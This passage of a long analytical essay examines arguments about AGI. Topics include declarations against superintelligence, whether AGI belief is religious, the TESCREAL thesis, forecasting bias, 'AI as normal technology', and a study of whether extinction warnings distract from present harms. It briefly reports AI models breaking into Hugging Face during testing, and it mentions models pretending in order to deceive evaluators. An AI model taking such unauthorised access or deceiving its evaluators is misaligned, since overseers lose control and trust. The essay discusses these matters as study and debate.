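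The usual reply is that declarations have preceded treaties. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued their manifesto against nuclear war in July 1955, and Werner Heisenberg and Max Born signed another that year (CBS News, 2025). The Russell–Einstein manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists discussed how to detect nuclear tests, and governments banned tests in the atmosphere in 1963. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not enforceable either, but states turned much of it into two binding treaties that came into force in 1976.

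These examples show that a declaration can help, but they don't include declarations that failed. In 2015 thousands of AI researchers called for a ban on autonomous weapons, and eleven years later there is still no treaty. In 2023 more than 30,000 people signed a letter asking AI companies to pause for six months, and no leading company did. The manifesto was also only one cause of the test ban, since fear of fallout and the Cuban Missile Crisis pushed governments towards it too.

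Russell and Einstein's manifesto had an organisation, Pugwash, that kept working on the details after newspapers lost interest. The Rome Declaration could have the same support, since Pugwash helped organise the meeting, according to its *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026). The Vatican adds a much larger audience. The physicist Brian Schmidt, quoted in Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026), thought he might reach a million people while the Pope could reach two billion.

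Time is a bigger difficulty. The test ban came eight years after the manifesto, and at that rate a treaty based on the Rome Declaration would arrive in 2034. Gong thought AI might match people at many tasks within two to five years, which would be before the treaty. The rule about launching nuclear weapons could be adopted sooner, because the United States and China accepted its substance in 2024.

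## Is belief in AGI a religion?

The declarations against superintelligence treat it as a technology that somebody might build, but some scholars think believing in it is closer to having a faith. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres says the ideas behind the pursuit of AGI amount to a "secular religion". Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, calls them "much more of an influential religion than most". Many of the people they describe dislike the comparison, and the dispute is partly about AI and partly about what a religion is.

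### Defining religion by content or by function

In 1871 the anthropologist Edward Tylor defined religion by its content, as belief in spiritual beings, and later anthropologists widened this to superhuman beings. The sociologist Émile Durkheim objected in 1912 that some Buddhists do without gods. He defined religion by its function, arguing that shared beliefs and practices about sacred things bind people into a moral community. The theologian Paul Tillich defined faith as a person's ultimate concern. Definitions by function include Buddhists who do without gods, but they also count communism and perhaps football as religions.

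Definitions of religion based on the content of beliefs are awkward to apply to AI. A superintelligence would be superhuman by definition, but chess programs are already superhuman at chess. Singler (2020), in *Blessed by the algorithm*, cites Randall Reed, a scholar of religion, who thinks people transfer three of God's traditional properties to superintelligent AI: unlimited power, unlimited knowledge and presence everywhere. A machine could outperform everyone at everything without any of these. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, describes the AGI that the industry promises as "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent". Belief in such a being would look religious, but OpenAI's charter defines AGI only by the work it can do.

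In 2002 Mitchell Howe, a futurist whom Singler quotes, rejected the comparison between God and the "Sysop", an imagined superintelligence that would run the world somewhat as a systems operator runs a computer network. Howe said that the Sysop would not expect worship, could not claim to have created the universe, would take orders from mortals and might never exist. His last point is the strongest, because few believers think of their god as something people might try and fail to build. His claim that the Sysop would take orders assumes that someone has already solved the alignment problem.

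Other people welcome the religious label. Giulio Prisco helped found the Turing Church, a transhumanist movement whose members expect to build gods, "become Gods, and resurrect the dead". The movement is a religion by either definition. Ray Kurzweil has called his work a "spiritual quest", and Anthony Levandowski registered a church.

If religion is defined by what it does for believers, whether belief in AGI counts as one varies from person to person. Torres grew up evangelical, lost that faith and then took up transhumanism, which filled "a religion-shaped hole", but has since left that too. Ozy Brennan, a writer in the San Francisco Bay Area's rationalist community, told Religion News Service about parties where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct. People in that community may well get meaning, friendship and an ultimate hope from their beliefs about AI. An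 economist could share their forecast of AGI by 2035 and their reasons for it, but worry mainly about its effect on wages and get none of these from the belief.

Geraci and Robinson say that people who advocate a future of cyborgs and immortal uploaded minds "have engaged in religious work", even if they are atheists. By this standard, the hope of overcoming death is enough to make a belief religious. But a doctor who wants to cure ageing with drugs has a similar hope, and most people would call the doctor's work medicine.

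### The Christian inheritance

The historian David Noble's *The Religion of Technology* (1997) is the longest account of where such hopes came from. He argued that from about the ninth century some European Christians came to see the useful arts as a way to recover the likeness to God that Adam had lost. Noble traced this idea from medieval monks through Francis Bacon and the Freemasons to four modern projects: nuclear weapons, spaceflight, artificial intelligence and genetic engineering. The Immanent Frame, an online forum about religion and secular life, treats AI as the latest chapter in Noble's history and asks what the singularity is "if not an apocalyptic fantasy about a messianic robot God".

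Noble's history best explains people who stated religious motives, as Bacon did. It explains much less about the present. Chinese companies are also trying to build AGI, in a country where few people are Christians, and the desire for profit or military power would be enough to explain much of the effort anywhere.

Robert Geraci's comparison is narrower and easier to check. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three main elements in early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and new bodies fit to live in it. He found all three in popular science books about robots and AI, especially those by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Geraci (2010) described the parallels in more detail in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*.

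| Element | Ancient apocalyptic writing | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Alienation | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies make people slow to learn, quick to forget and certain to die |
| A new world | God's kingdom, purified of evil | A virtual world, and later a universe turned into a thinking computer |
| New bodies | Glorified, angelic bodies | Minds copied into machines |
| The dead | God raises them | Computers simulate them so closely that the copy counts as the person |
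| Why it must happen | God has ordained it | Evolution and technical progress lead there inevitably |

The parallels are close, but Geraci acknowledges exceptions. Nearly all these writers reject God, and the engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains instead of leaving their bodies behind. The pattern also comes from books about uploading minds, and a person can expect AGI without expecting uploading. It fits poorly with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's warning that building superintelligence would kill everyone, because ancient apocalypses promised the faithful a kingdom afterwards.

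Geraci compared Japan with the United States. Shinto priests performed rites when Japanese factories installed early industrial robots, and in 1928 some people prayed to a golden automaton built to celebrate Emperor Hirohito's accession. In Shinto, both natural and man-made things can have sacred power, and Geraci thinks this helps explain why the Japanese welcome robots into ordinary life without needing them to bring salvation. He may be right, but the two countries also differ in their labour markets, their films and much else, and comparing only two countries can't separate these causes.

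Geraci thought the promises mattered to public debate and research funding "whether or not they are plausible", and he did not claim to have refuted anyone.

### Blessed by the algorithm

Kurzweil and Moravec wrote whole books, but Beth Singler, an anthropologist then at Cambridge, wanted to know how ordinary people talk. She searched Twitter for the phrase "blessed by the algorithm" and found 181 tweets between 7 September 2014 and 9 October 2019. She sorted them by hand into seven types:

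| Type of tweet | Number |
|---|---|
| General or abstract | 54 |
| Luck in gig work, such as driving for Lyft | 33 |
| Success or failure of something the user had posted | 31 |
| Good recommendations | 19 |
| Specifically religious elements | 15 |
| Negative | 7 |
| Science fiction | 3 |
| More than one type | 19 |

Eleven of the mixed tweets also had religious elements, bringing the total to 26, or about 14%. Some users prayed to "the algorithm gods", and one wrote that only the most virtuous media consumers would receive a blessing. Only seven tweets in the same period used the phrase "cursed by the algorithm". The number of tweets peaked in March 2018, after a Twitter executive reported hearing "blessed by the algorithm" from a Lyft driver who'd had a good day.

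Singler knows that many of these people were joking, but she argues that jokes and metaphors still shape how people think, and can give a new religious movement a tradition to point to. Evolvi (2023), in *Comment by Evolvi to Singler*, reads the article as evidence against the theory of disenchantment, roughly the idea that science and technology drive out magic and religion. The study is too small to support such a broad conclusion. Singler found about three tweets a month, and because she searched for the word "blessed", her results cannot show how often people use religious language about software. She does not claim that the phrase was spreading.

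The tweets also have little to do with AGI. They concern algorithms that ranked videos and assigned taxi rides. These algorithms affected people's incomes in ways they could neither see nor control, much as the weather affects a farmer's. This suggests that religious language about AI may come from depending on something obscure, as well as from hopes of immortality. If so, it could become more common as people rely on AI more, whatever they believe about superintelligence.

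### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru and Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to a less respectable ancestor than Christianity. They introduced the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 and published their full argument in the journal First Monday in April 2024. The letters stand for seven overlapping movements:

- Transhumanism, the wish to overcome human limits through technology.
- Extropianism, a movement of the 1990s whose members discussed mind uploading and life on other planets.
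- Singularitarianism, the belief that the singularity would be good and that people should help to bring it about.
- Cosmism, in its modern form a vision of people merging with technology and spreading through the universe.
- Rationalism, here the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's web forum LessWrong.
- Effective altruism, the attempt to work out by evidence and reasoning how to do the most good.
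- Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from the research institute that Gebru founded, presents the paper as an answer to the question of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers can test a system built for a particular job, but AGI has no defined job, so nobody can properly test it for safety.
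2. Companies and researchers nevertheless treat building it as a goal that needs no defence.
3. The TESCREAL movements explain why, because they promise a utopia that AGI would deliver.
4. Those movements descend from the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was an outspoken eugenicist.
5. The prejudices of the eugenicists survive in the movements and lead to systems that harm marginalised people.

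Gebru and Torres add that the bundle, like Christianity, offers both a utopia and an apocalypse. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, takes up this comparison and argues that the threat of apocalypse "animates their quest to develop it first". That describes Anthropic's reasoning fairly well, since the company justifies building powerful AI partly by the danger of leaving it to others, but not that of Yudkowsky, who wants nobody to develop superintelligence.

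There is good evidence that these movements influenced the companies. Sam Altman has said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, and several of Anthropic's founders and some of its early backers had ties to effective altruism. But the goal of building AGI is older than most of these movements. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, made a similar complaint to Religion News Service, calling the thesis "highly polemical" and saying that it ignores strands of AI's history that don't fit. Torres replied, without supplying that history, that the idea is still new, that more people are using it, and that a movement so powerful and often racist gives critics good reason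 to be upset.

The link to eugenics is weaker than the link to the companies. Huxley connects eugenics to transhumanism, but much of effective altruism came from arguments about giving money to the world's poor, and buying mosquito nets for children in Malawi does not obviously continue Huxley's work. Where people in these movements hold racist views, critics can object to those views directly, and the objection is just as strong without any link to eugenics.

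In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative. Brennan's main example is the investor Marc Andreessen, who expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, whereas many people who worry about AI safety think it could kill everybody or let people live for ever around a star. Torres regards such differences as disagreements within one movement, because both camps want a civilisation that spreads through space. Whether the grouping is useful therefore depends on the question. It might help a historian who wants to know why so many people in California talk about other galaxies, but it would mislead a senator who wants to know who will vote to stop the next training run, because it includes both the strongest supporters and the strongest opponents of stopping.

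Brennan also objects to the charge that transhumanists favour extinction, saying that few people hate death as much as Yudkowsky does. Brennan and Torres disagree partly because they mean different things by "extinction". If everyone copied their minds into machines and gave up their bodies, Torres would say that humanity had died out. Brennan thinks a copy with the same memories, personality and preferences could still be the same person. Philosophers have argued for centuries about what makes someone the same person, and knowing who once supported eugenics does not help to answer that question.

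### From a resemblance to a refutation

Some critics go on to argue that the religious or ideological roots of these beliefs discredit them. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a survey of the quarrel between researchers in AI ethics and in alignment, reports the charge that TESCREAL ideas undermine alignment's "moral and intellectual legitimacy". Put in terms of religion, the debunking argument has four steps:

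1. Belief in AGI has the form of a religion, with a paradise, a day of judgement and a faithful few who see it coming.
2. People hold religious beliefs because of hope, fear and upbringing, not evidence.
3. People therefore believe in AGI because of hope, fear and upbringing.
4. The belief is therefore not credible.

Religious readers will reject the second step. Even if they accept the second step, the third doesn't follow, because two beliefs can have the same structure but different causes. An engineer, for example, may have come to expect AGI by watching test scores rise. The last step commits the genetic fallacy of treating a belief's origin as settling whether the belief is true.

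A theory that resembles a religious story can still be right. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun from a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle, who preferred a universe with no beginning, suspected that people liked the theory because it resembled Genesis. Perhaps some did, but in 1965 radio astronomers reported a faint radiation from every part of the sky, which Lemaître's theory could explain and Hoyle's could not easily. Most cosmologists then accepted that Lemaître had been broadly right.

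*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, claims that the critics' attacks on millenarianism also echo Christian debates, those of the early and middle twentieth century. If theological origins were enough to refute an idea, this would count against Gebru and Torres as much as against Kurzweil.

Knowing why someone believes something still matters, but only for deciding how much weight to give their testimony. If an enthusiast would predict AGI within ten years whether or not it was coming, the prediction isn't evidence either way. A listener who thought the chance was 30% before hearing it should still think so afterwards, and should not lower the figure to zero, because debunking the enthusiast's belief leaves the other evidence unchanged.

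Reed thought it understandable that people describe AI as godlike, but added that a superintelligence might actually gain godlike power. Singler answered that Reed had missed how far such scenarios are products of apocalyptic cultures. Both may be right, because a culture with many stories about the end of the world could still build something dangerous.

People also use the religious label to discredit their opponents. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's house, and prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man who had written about AI causing extinction and whose family say he has a history of mental illness. Andreessen blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult". Yudkowsky, an obvious target of that remark, condemned the attack and insisted that only law can prevent extinction. Yet according to Torres, Andreessen and Yudkowsky belong to the same religion. Because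 any side can apply the label to any other, it is not much help in deciding who is right about AI.

### What happened with nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a useful test of the debunking argument because they attracted the same kind of language and the outcome is now known. In a 1909 book, the chemist Frederick Soddy wrote that a race able to release the energy in atoms could turn the whole world into "one smiling Garden of Eden". The book inspired H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about "atomic bombs". The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932 and the next year thought of the chain reaction that would make such bombs possible.

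The language became grander after the bomb was built. Robert Oppenheimer named the first test Trinity. Brigadier General Thomas Farrell, who watched it, wrote that it made people feel blasphemous for tampering with forces reserved to the Almighty. President Truman wondered in his diary whether the bomb was the fire prophesied in the time of Noah. Geraci's *Robots and the Sacred in Science and Science Fiction* uses the theologian Rudolf Otto's account of the holy, as something that both terrifies and attracts, to describe how people react to intelligent machines in fiction. Farrell's report of a real explosion fits Otto's account at least as well.

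A sceptic in 1935 could have made a strong debunking case against atomic energy. The idea came from a writer who promised Eden, spread through a novel, and appealed to people who hoped to save the world or feared its end. Ten years later, two atomic bombs killed well over 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

But other predictions in the same style failed. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1954 that people's children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter", but households still pay for the electricity they use. After the Second World War, many scientists thought that only a world government could prevent another nuclear war, but there has been neither a world government nor another nuclear war. The prediction that nuclear war would destroy civilisation remains untested. All these predictions were worded in much the same way, so no one could tell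 from the wording which were true.

This history removes an objection to AGI but doesn't provide an argument for it. By the spring of 1939, physicists had split the uranium atom, measured the energy released and shown that fission gave off the neutrons a chain reaction would need. They could then calculate roughly what a bomb required. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence that would let them calculate what building a superintelligence would take, or what one would do.

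### Whether hope and fear distort forecasts

The debunking argument is better without the appeal to religion. People who badly want AGI, or are terrified of it, may overestimate how soon it will come and how much it will change the world. Anyone can check this claim about bias against the record of past forecasts.

Geraci remarks in *Engineering Prophecies* that prophetic books have a poor record of producing apocalypses, and that being able to answer someone's emails is a long way from being a godlike machine. AI systems now do much harder work than answering emails, but forecasts still depend on what AGI is compared with. Every past prediction that history was about to end has failed, so a forecaster who groups AGI with those predictions will give it almost no chance. But many predicted inventions, including aeroplanes and moon rockets, did arrive, so choosing which group AGI belongs to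 comes close to assuming the answer.

If the predicted date of AGI kept moving back, that would be one sign of bias. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third put it 16 to 25 years ahead, no matter when the forecaster was writing. That looks suspicious, because a date about twenty years away is close enough to excite people but too distant for the forecaster to be proved wrong soon.

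A moving date isn't proof, however. Suppose AGI had a steady 5% chance of arriving each year. The average wait would be twenty years, and after ten years without AGI it would still be twenty, so an honest forecaster would keep saying "twenty years". But at 5% a year, the chance of getting through sixty years without AGI is only about one in twenty. By then, the forecaster should suspect that 5% was too high.

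Predicted dates can also move closer. In a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in late 2023, 2,778 AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. The researchers may have been excited by ChatGPT, or they may have learned from it. We could tell which by checking whether they also push their dates back when progress disappoints them, as people who are really forecasting would.

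A more serious sign is a claim that no event could refute. The followers of William Miller, an American preacher, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he did not, some of them concluded that the date was right but the event had happened in heaven, where nobody could check. Their movement became the Seventh-day Adventist Church. Because there is no agreed test for AGI, a company that promised it by a certain year can similarly avoid being proved wrong by deciding afterwards what counts as AGI. When OpenAI's president said in September 2026 that he believed AGI had arrived, he named no test that could have shown him wrong.

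Some warnings about AGI treat a model that behaves badly as dangerous, and a model that behaves well as dangerous too because it may be pretending. Behaviour then cannot count as evidence either way. The worry has some basis, since models can pretend, but people who hold it should say what would reassure them. One example would be a method of reading a model's aims from its internal workings that had already caught models trained to deceive. Likewise, sceptics who still say, after each new proof, that machines only imitate thought should name a result that would change their minds.

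Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, discusses Elon Musk's forecast that "money won't matter in 2036". Kahn first took it seriously as economics, then decided that it was a religious vision, like the lion lying down with the lamb. But Musk gave a date, so anyone can check in 2036 whether people still need money to buy things. Calling the forecast eschatology therefore judges it too leniently. The objection Musk would have to answer is Kahn's simpler one, that there is no particular reason to expect AI to abolish money by then.

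Evidence that hope or fear has distorted AGI forecasts is so far mixed. According to one popular theory, futurists predict that AGI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala looked for this pattern and did not find it. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a typical estimate of 3% for AI causing human extinction by 2100, about eight times the estimate from people with excellent records in general forecasting. Alarm or self-importance might explain the specialists' higher estimate, but they were more accurate on another question, whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists gave this a chance of about 9% and the general forecasters about 2%, so both groups underestimated AI's progress, and it happened in July 2025. Success in predicting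 a mathematics result is little evidence of skill in predicting extinction, though, and nobody can ever build a record of successful predictions about that.

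## Is AGI a turning point, and who gains from saying so?

Financial interest can distort forecasts of AGI as easily as hope or fear can, and some critics of the turning-point claim begin by asking who profits from it. Others argue that AI will spread no faster than earlier technologies did, that warnings of extinction distract from the people AI is already harming, or that any given century is very unlikely to be the decisive one.

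### Inevitability and the people who profit from it

In The American Prospect (2021), Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organise a staff walkout at Google, and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman reviewed *The Age of AI*. In the book, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher argue that AI challenges the primacy of human reason. Whittaker and Suchman noticed that the three often repeat that AI is "already ubiquitous", will "inevitably" change people and cannot be "uninvented". They thought the three had to keep saying this because it isn't true. In their account, campaigners against facial recognition and workplace surveillance had begun to win, and companies that had planned their growth around AI being used everywhere needed the public to believe it had no choice.

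Whittaker and Suchman had good evidence that Schmidt and Huttenlocher had an interest in promoting AI. Schmidt, a former head of Google, had just chaired a government commission that recommended $40 billion of federal investment in AI. Huttenlocher ran a computing college at MIT that was founded with a $350 million gift from the financier Stephen Schwarzman. Whittaker and Suchman argue that the book and the commission's report both treat the big companies' computers as critical national infrastructure, propose remedies that would enrich those companies, and make them look too important to regulate or break up. Their charge that the book advertises Google's products is weaker, because only one of the three systems it opens with, AlphaZero, came from Google's DeepMind. The model that found the drug halicin came from MIT, and GPT-3 came from OpenAI. They also wrote that the almost divine AI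 in the book "bears no resemblance" to what companies were developing. That was fair in 2021, but language models have since become much more capable.

James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), extends the argument from one book to a whole industry. He describes how a forecast of AGI can help to fulfil itself. Investors put in money because AGI seems near, researchers follow the money, and governments delay regulation for fear of handicapping their own companies. Other kinds of AI then lose funding and staff, so the future comes to match the prediction whether or not the prediction was sound. O'Sullivan concludes that the fundamental question "isn't whether AGI is coming, but who benefits" from the belief.

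Both questions matter, but a speaker's profit, like a belief's religious roots, does not settle whether a claim is true. The claim that AGI is inevitable, however, becomes truer as more people believe it, because people who think resistance is useless will not resist. On this point, O'Sullivan's objection is about more than motives.

Taken literally, the inevitability claim is false. Nearly all the most advanced AI chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, which depends on machines that only one Dutch company makes, so a few governments acting together could slow the work a great deal. People have also held back from things they could probably do. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and nobody is known to have cloned a human baby since, though doing so offered little profit and no military advantage. The Soviet Union, however, signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and secretly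 built the largest programme of such weapons in history. Stopping AGI would be possible but hard, whether or not the people who point out the difficulty are rich.

O'Sullivan's remedies include citizens' assemblies with real authority, proof of safety before a company releases a system, and international limits on the most dangerous research. He recommends them because "different choices would produce different futures". The most demanding of the three criteria for a turning point is that the future depends on present choices, and he agrees with the people he criticises on this more than he admits.

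It can also be hard to tell which claim serves a company's interest. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) connects talk of self-improving AI with Anthropic's sale of shares that November. Two weeks before the sale, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic had redacted the evidence METR found most useful. This looks like publicity that nobody could check, but in August Anthropic had publicly reported that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that METR, using the private version of the same report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

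A company trying to impress investors would have overstated its models' capabilities, while one trying to look safe might understate them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Self-interest could explain either error equally well, so we can only tell which one occurred from the measurements.

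### AI as an ordinary technology

A critic can accept that AI companies are sincere and that their models will keep improving, yet still doubt that AGI would be a turning point. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, that its economic effects will take decades, and that governments should treat it accordingly. The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet.

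In their main argument, they distinguish several stages that people tend to confuse. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn the method into products. People and organisations then decide whether to use the products, and slowly rearrange their work around them. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can go, and a laboratory breakthrough speeds up only the first.

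Electricity is the standard example. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their factories so that each machine had its own motor.

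Slow stages limit how much AI can shorten the wait for a new drug. If a hypothetical drug takes four years to find and eight years to test, and AI makes finding it ten times as fast, the total falls from 12 years to 8.4, a reduction of 30%. Even if finding the drug took no time, patients would still wait eight years for testing.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing share of their working time supervising AI. They think superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea. They oppose drastic policies based on the fear of losing control of AI, which they think would do a lot of harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They prefer policies that build resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb shocks and recover.

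Narayanan and Kapoor restated the thesis five months later in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They say that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that the harm some people have suffered from flattering chatbots surprised most observers. The core of their thesis is that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", which gives society many chances to intervene. They apply this even to AI that improves itself, arguing that a cleverer design does not remove external limits such as laws or clinical trials. In the subtitle of an earlier essay, "AGI is not a milestone", they denied that any capability threshold "will lead to sudden impacts". Their book on the subject is due in 2027.

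Critics have objected to the word "normal" for opposite reasons. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, Watters (2026) argues that the label is itself a story of inevitable progress, in which science always moves in one direction and people must adjust. This objection applies more to the label than to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since they reject the idea that technology determines its own future. *AI is not normal technology* argues instead that gradual effects do not make AI continuous with what came before. This is logically correct, since writing took thousands of years to reach most people even though nothing like it had existed before.

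The thesis is also compatible with more of the turning-point claim than its title suggests. Electricity changed the lives of almost everyone, and no modern society could give it up, so it easily passes the tests of scale and irreversibility. But Narayanan and Kapoor deny that a few people in a few laboratories will soon make the choices that determine the long-run outcome. They expect thousands of regulators, employers and hospitals to make those choices over several decades. If they are right, AGI would be a turning point more like the printing press than the nuclear bomb.

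### Fast research and a slow economy

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic models. METR used a combined index of test scores to compare recent progress with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

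| How METR measured it | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the same tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On the main estimate, AI assistance would then have raised the pace by about 72%, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. But most of the tests have clear answers, unlike much real work. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Outsiders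 therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust.

Mathematics provides evidence that nobody has to take on trust. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day over an error, as Retraction Watch reported. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Within days Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, notes that Google was also producing proofs by then. An estimate of progress based on these results alone would be very high, but answers in mathematics are much easier to check than those in most other work.

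Google DeepMind described a different experience in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, and its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind attributed one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. In an interview published in late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The company may have changed its mind, or the two statements may describe different things. The October figures show that AI can write most of a company's code without making its research much faster, possibly because writing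 code was not what held the research up.

The wider economy has changed much less than mathematics. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres had raised American output by about 0.3%, or roughly $90 billion. Much of the spending goes on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. With the effect of higher share prices, the total is about 0.6%. These gains come from spending on AI rather than from using it, and Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". In November, the historian Lee Vinsel told other historians in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* that people were adopting generative AI in the most normal, even boring, way imaginable.

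Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all of this, because they predicted fast invention and slow adoption. But they could accept almost anything that happens in a laboratory. They call their thesis "almost tautological" to people who share it, so they need to state what would count against it. One candidate is a year in which measured productivity jumped across many industries.

Some evidence already contradicts the claim that risks arise only when AI is deployed. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were still being tested, and no customer, regulator or employer had yet had a chance to make decisions about them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that connecting a model to outside systems is a kind of deployment, but then deployment would include what companies do before release, and choices made in the laboratory would be among those that matter most. Researchers can also start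 using a model the same day they invent it, so the delay between invention and use is shortest in AI research, and any sudden effects of AI are likely to begin there.

### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who works at the institute Timnit Gebru founded, regard the debate about superintelligence as part of the sales pitch for AI. In *The AI Con* (2025) they argue that people who promise an AI paradise and people who warn of an AI apocalypse both exaggerate what the technology can do. They say both groups also distract the public from the people AI is harming now, such as badly paid data labelers and families who lose benefits because of faulty software. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* had given similar advice, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

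A commentator in Undark asked "why Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggested that it costs companies less to warn about a hypothetical threat than to deal with immediate harm. Sinha (2026) renewed the complaint in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* after President Trump told the United Nations that AI should be called "super intelligence". Sinha thinks such words misdirect public concern and derail lawmaking.

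The charge of exaggeration is weaker than it was when Bender and Hanna wrote, because a system that proves famous theorems is not merely hype. But strength in mathematics does not make AI reliable elsewhere. In 2020, for example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family because facial recognition software had matched him to a thief he did not closely resemble.

The charge of distraction is a claim about how people respond to warnings, so experiments can test it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three of them online between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each participant joined a group at random:

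- One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence.
- Another read five about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation.
- Another read five about AI's benefits.
- A control group read nothing.

Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' articles would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. If warnings of extinction distract people from immediate harms, those who read the warnings should rate these harms lower than the control group does.

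| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of reading about existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36, not significant after correction |
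| | June | 1–10 | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42, just short of significance after correction |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11, not significant |

The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of them would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. Only one result in the table, the fall of 0.42 in May, supports the distraction charge, and it disappeared in the larger June experiment. In every group, participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

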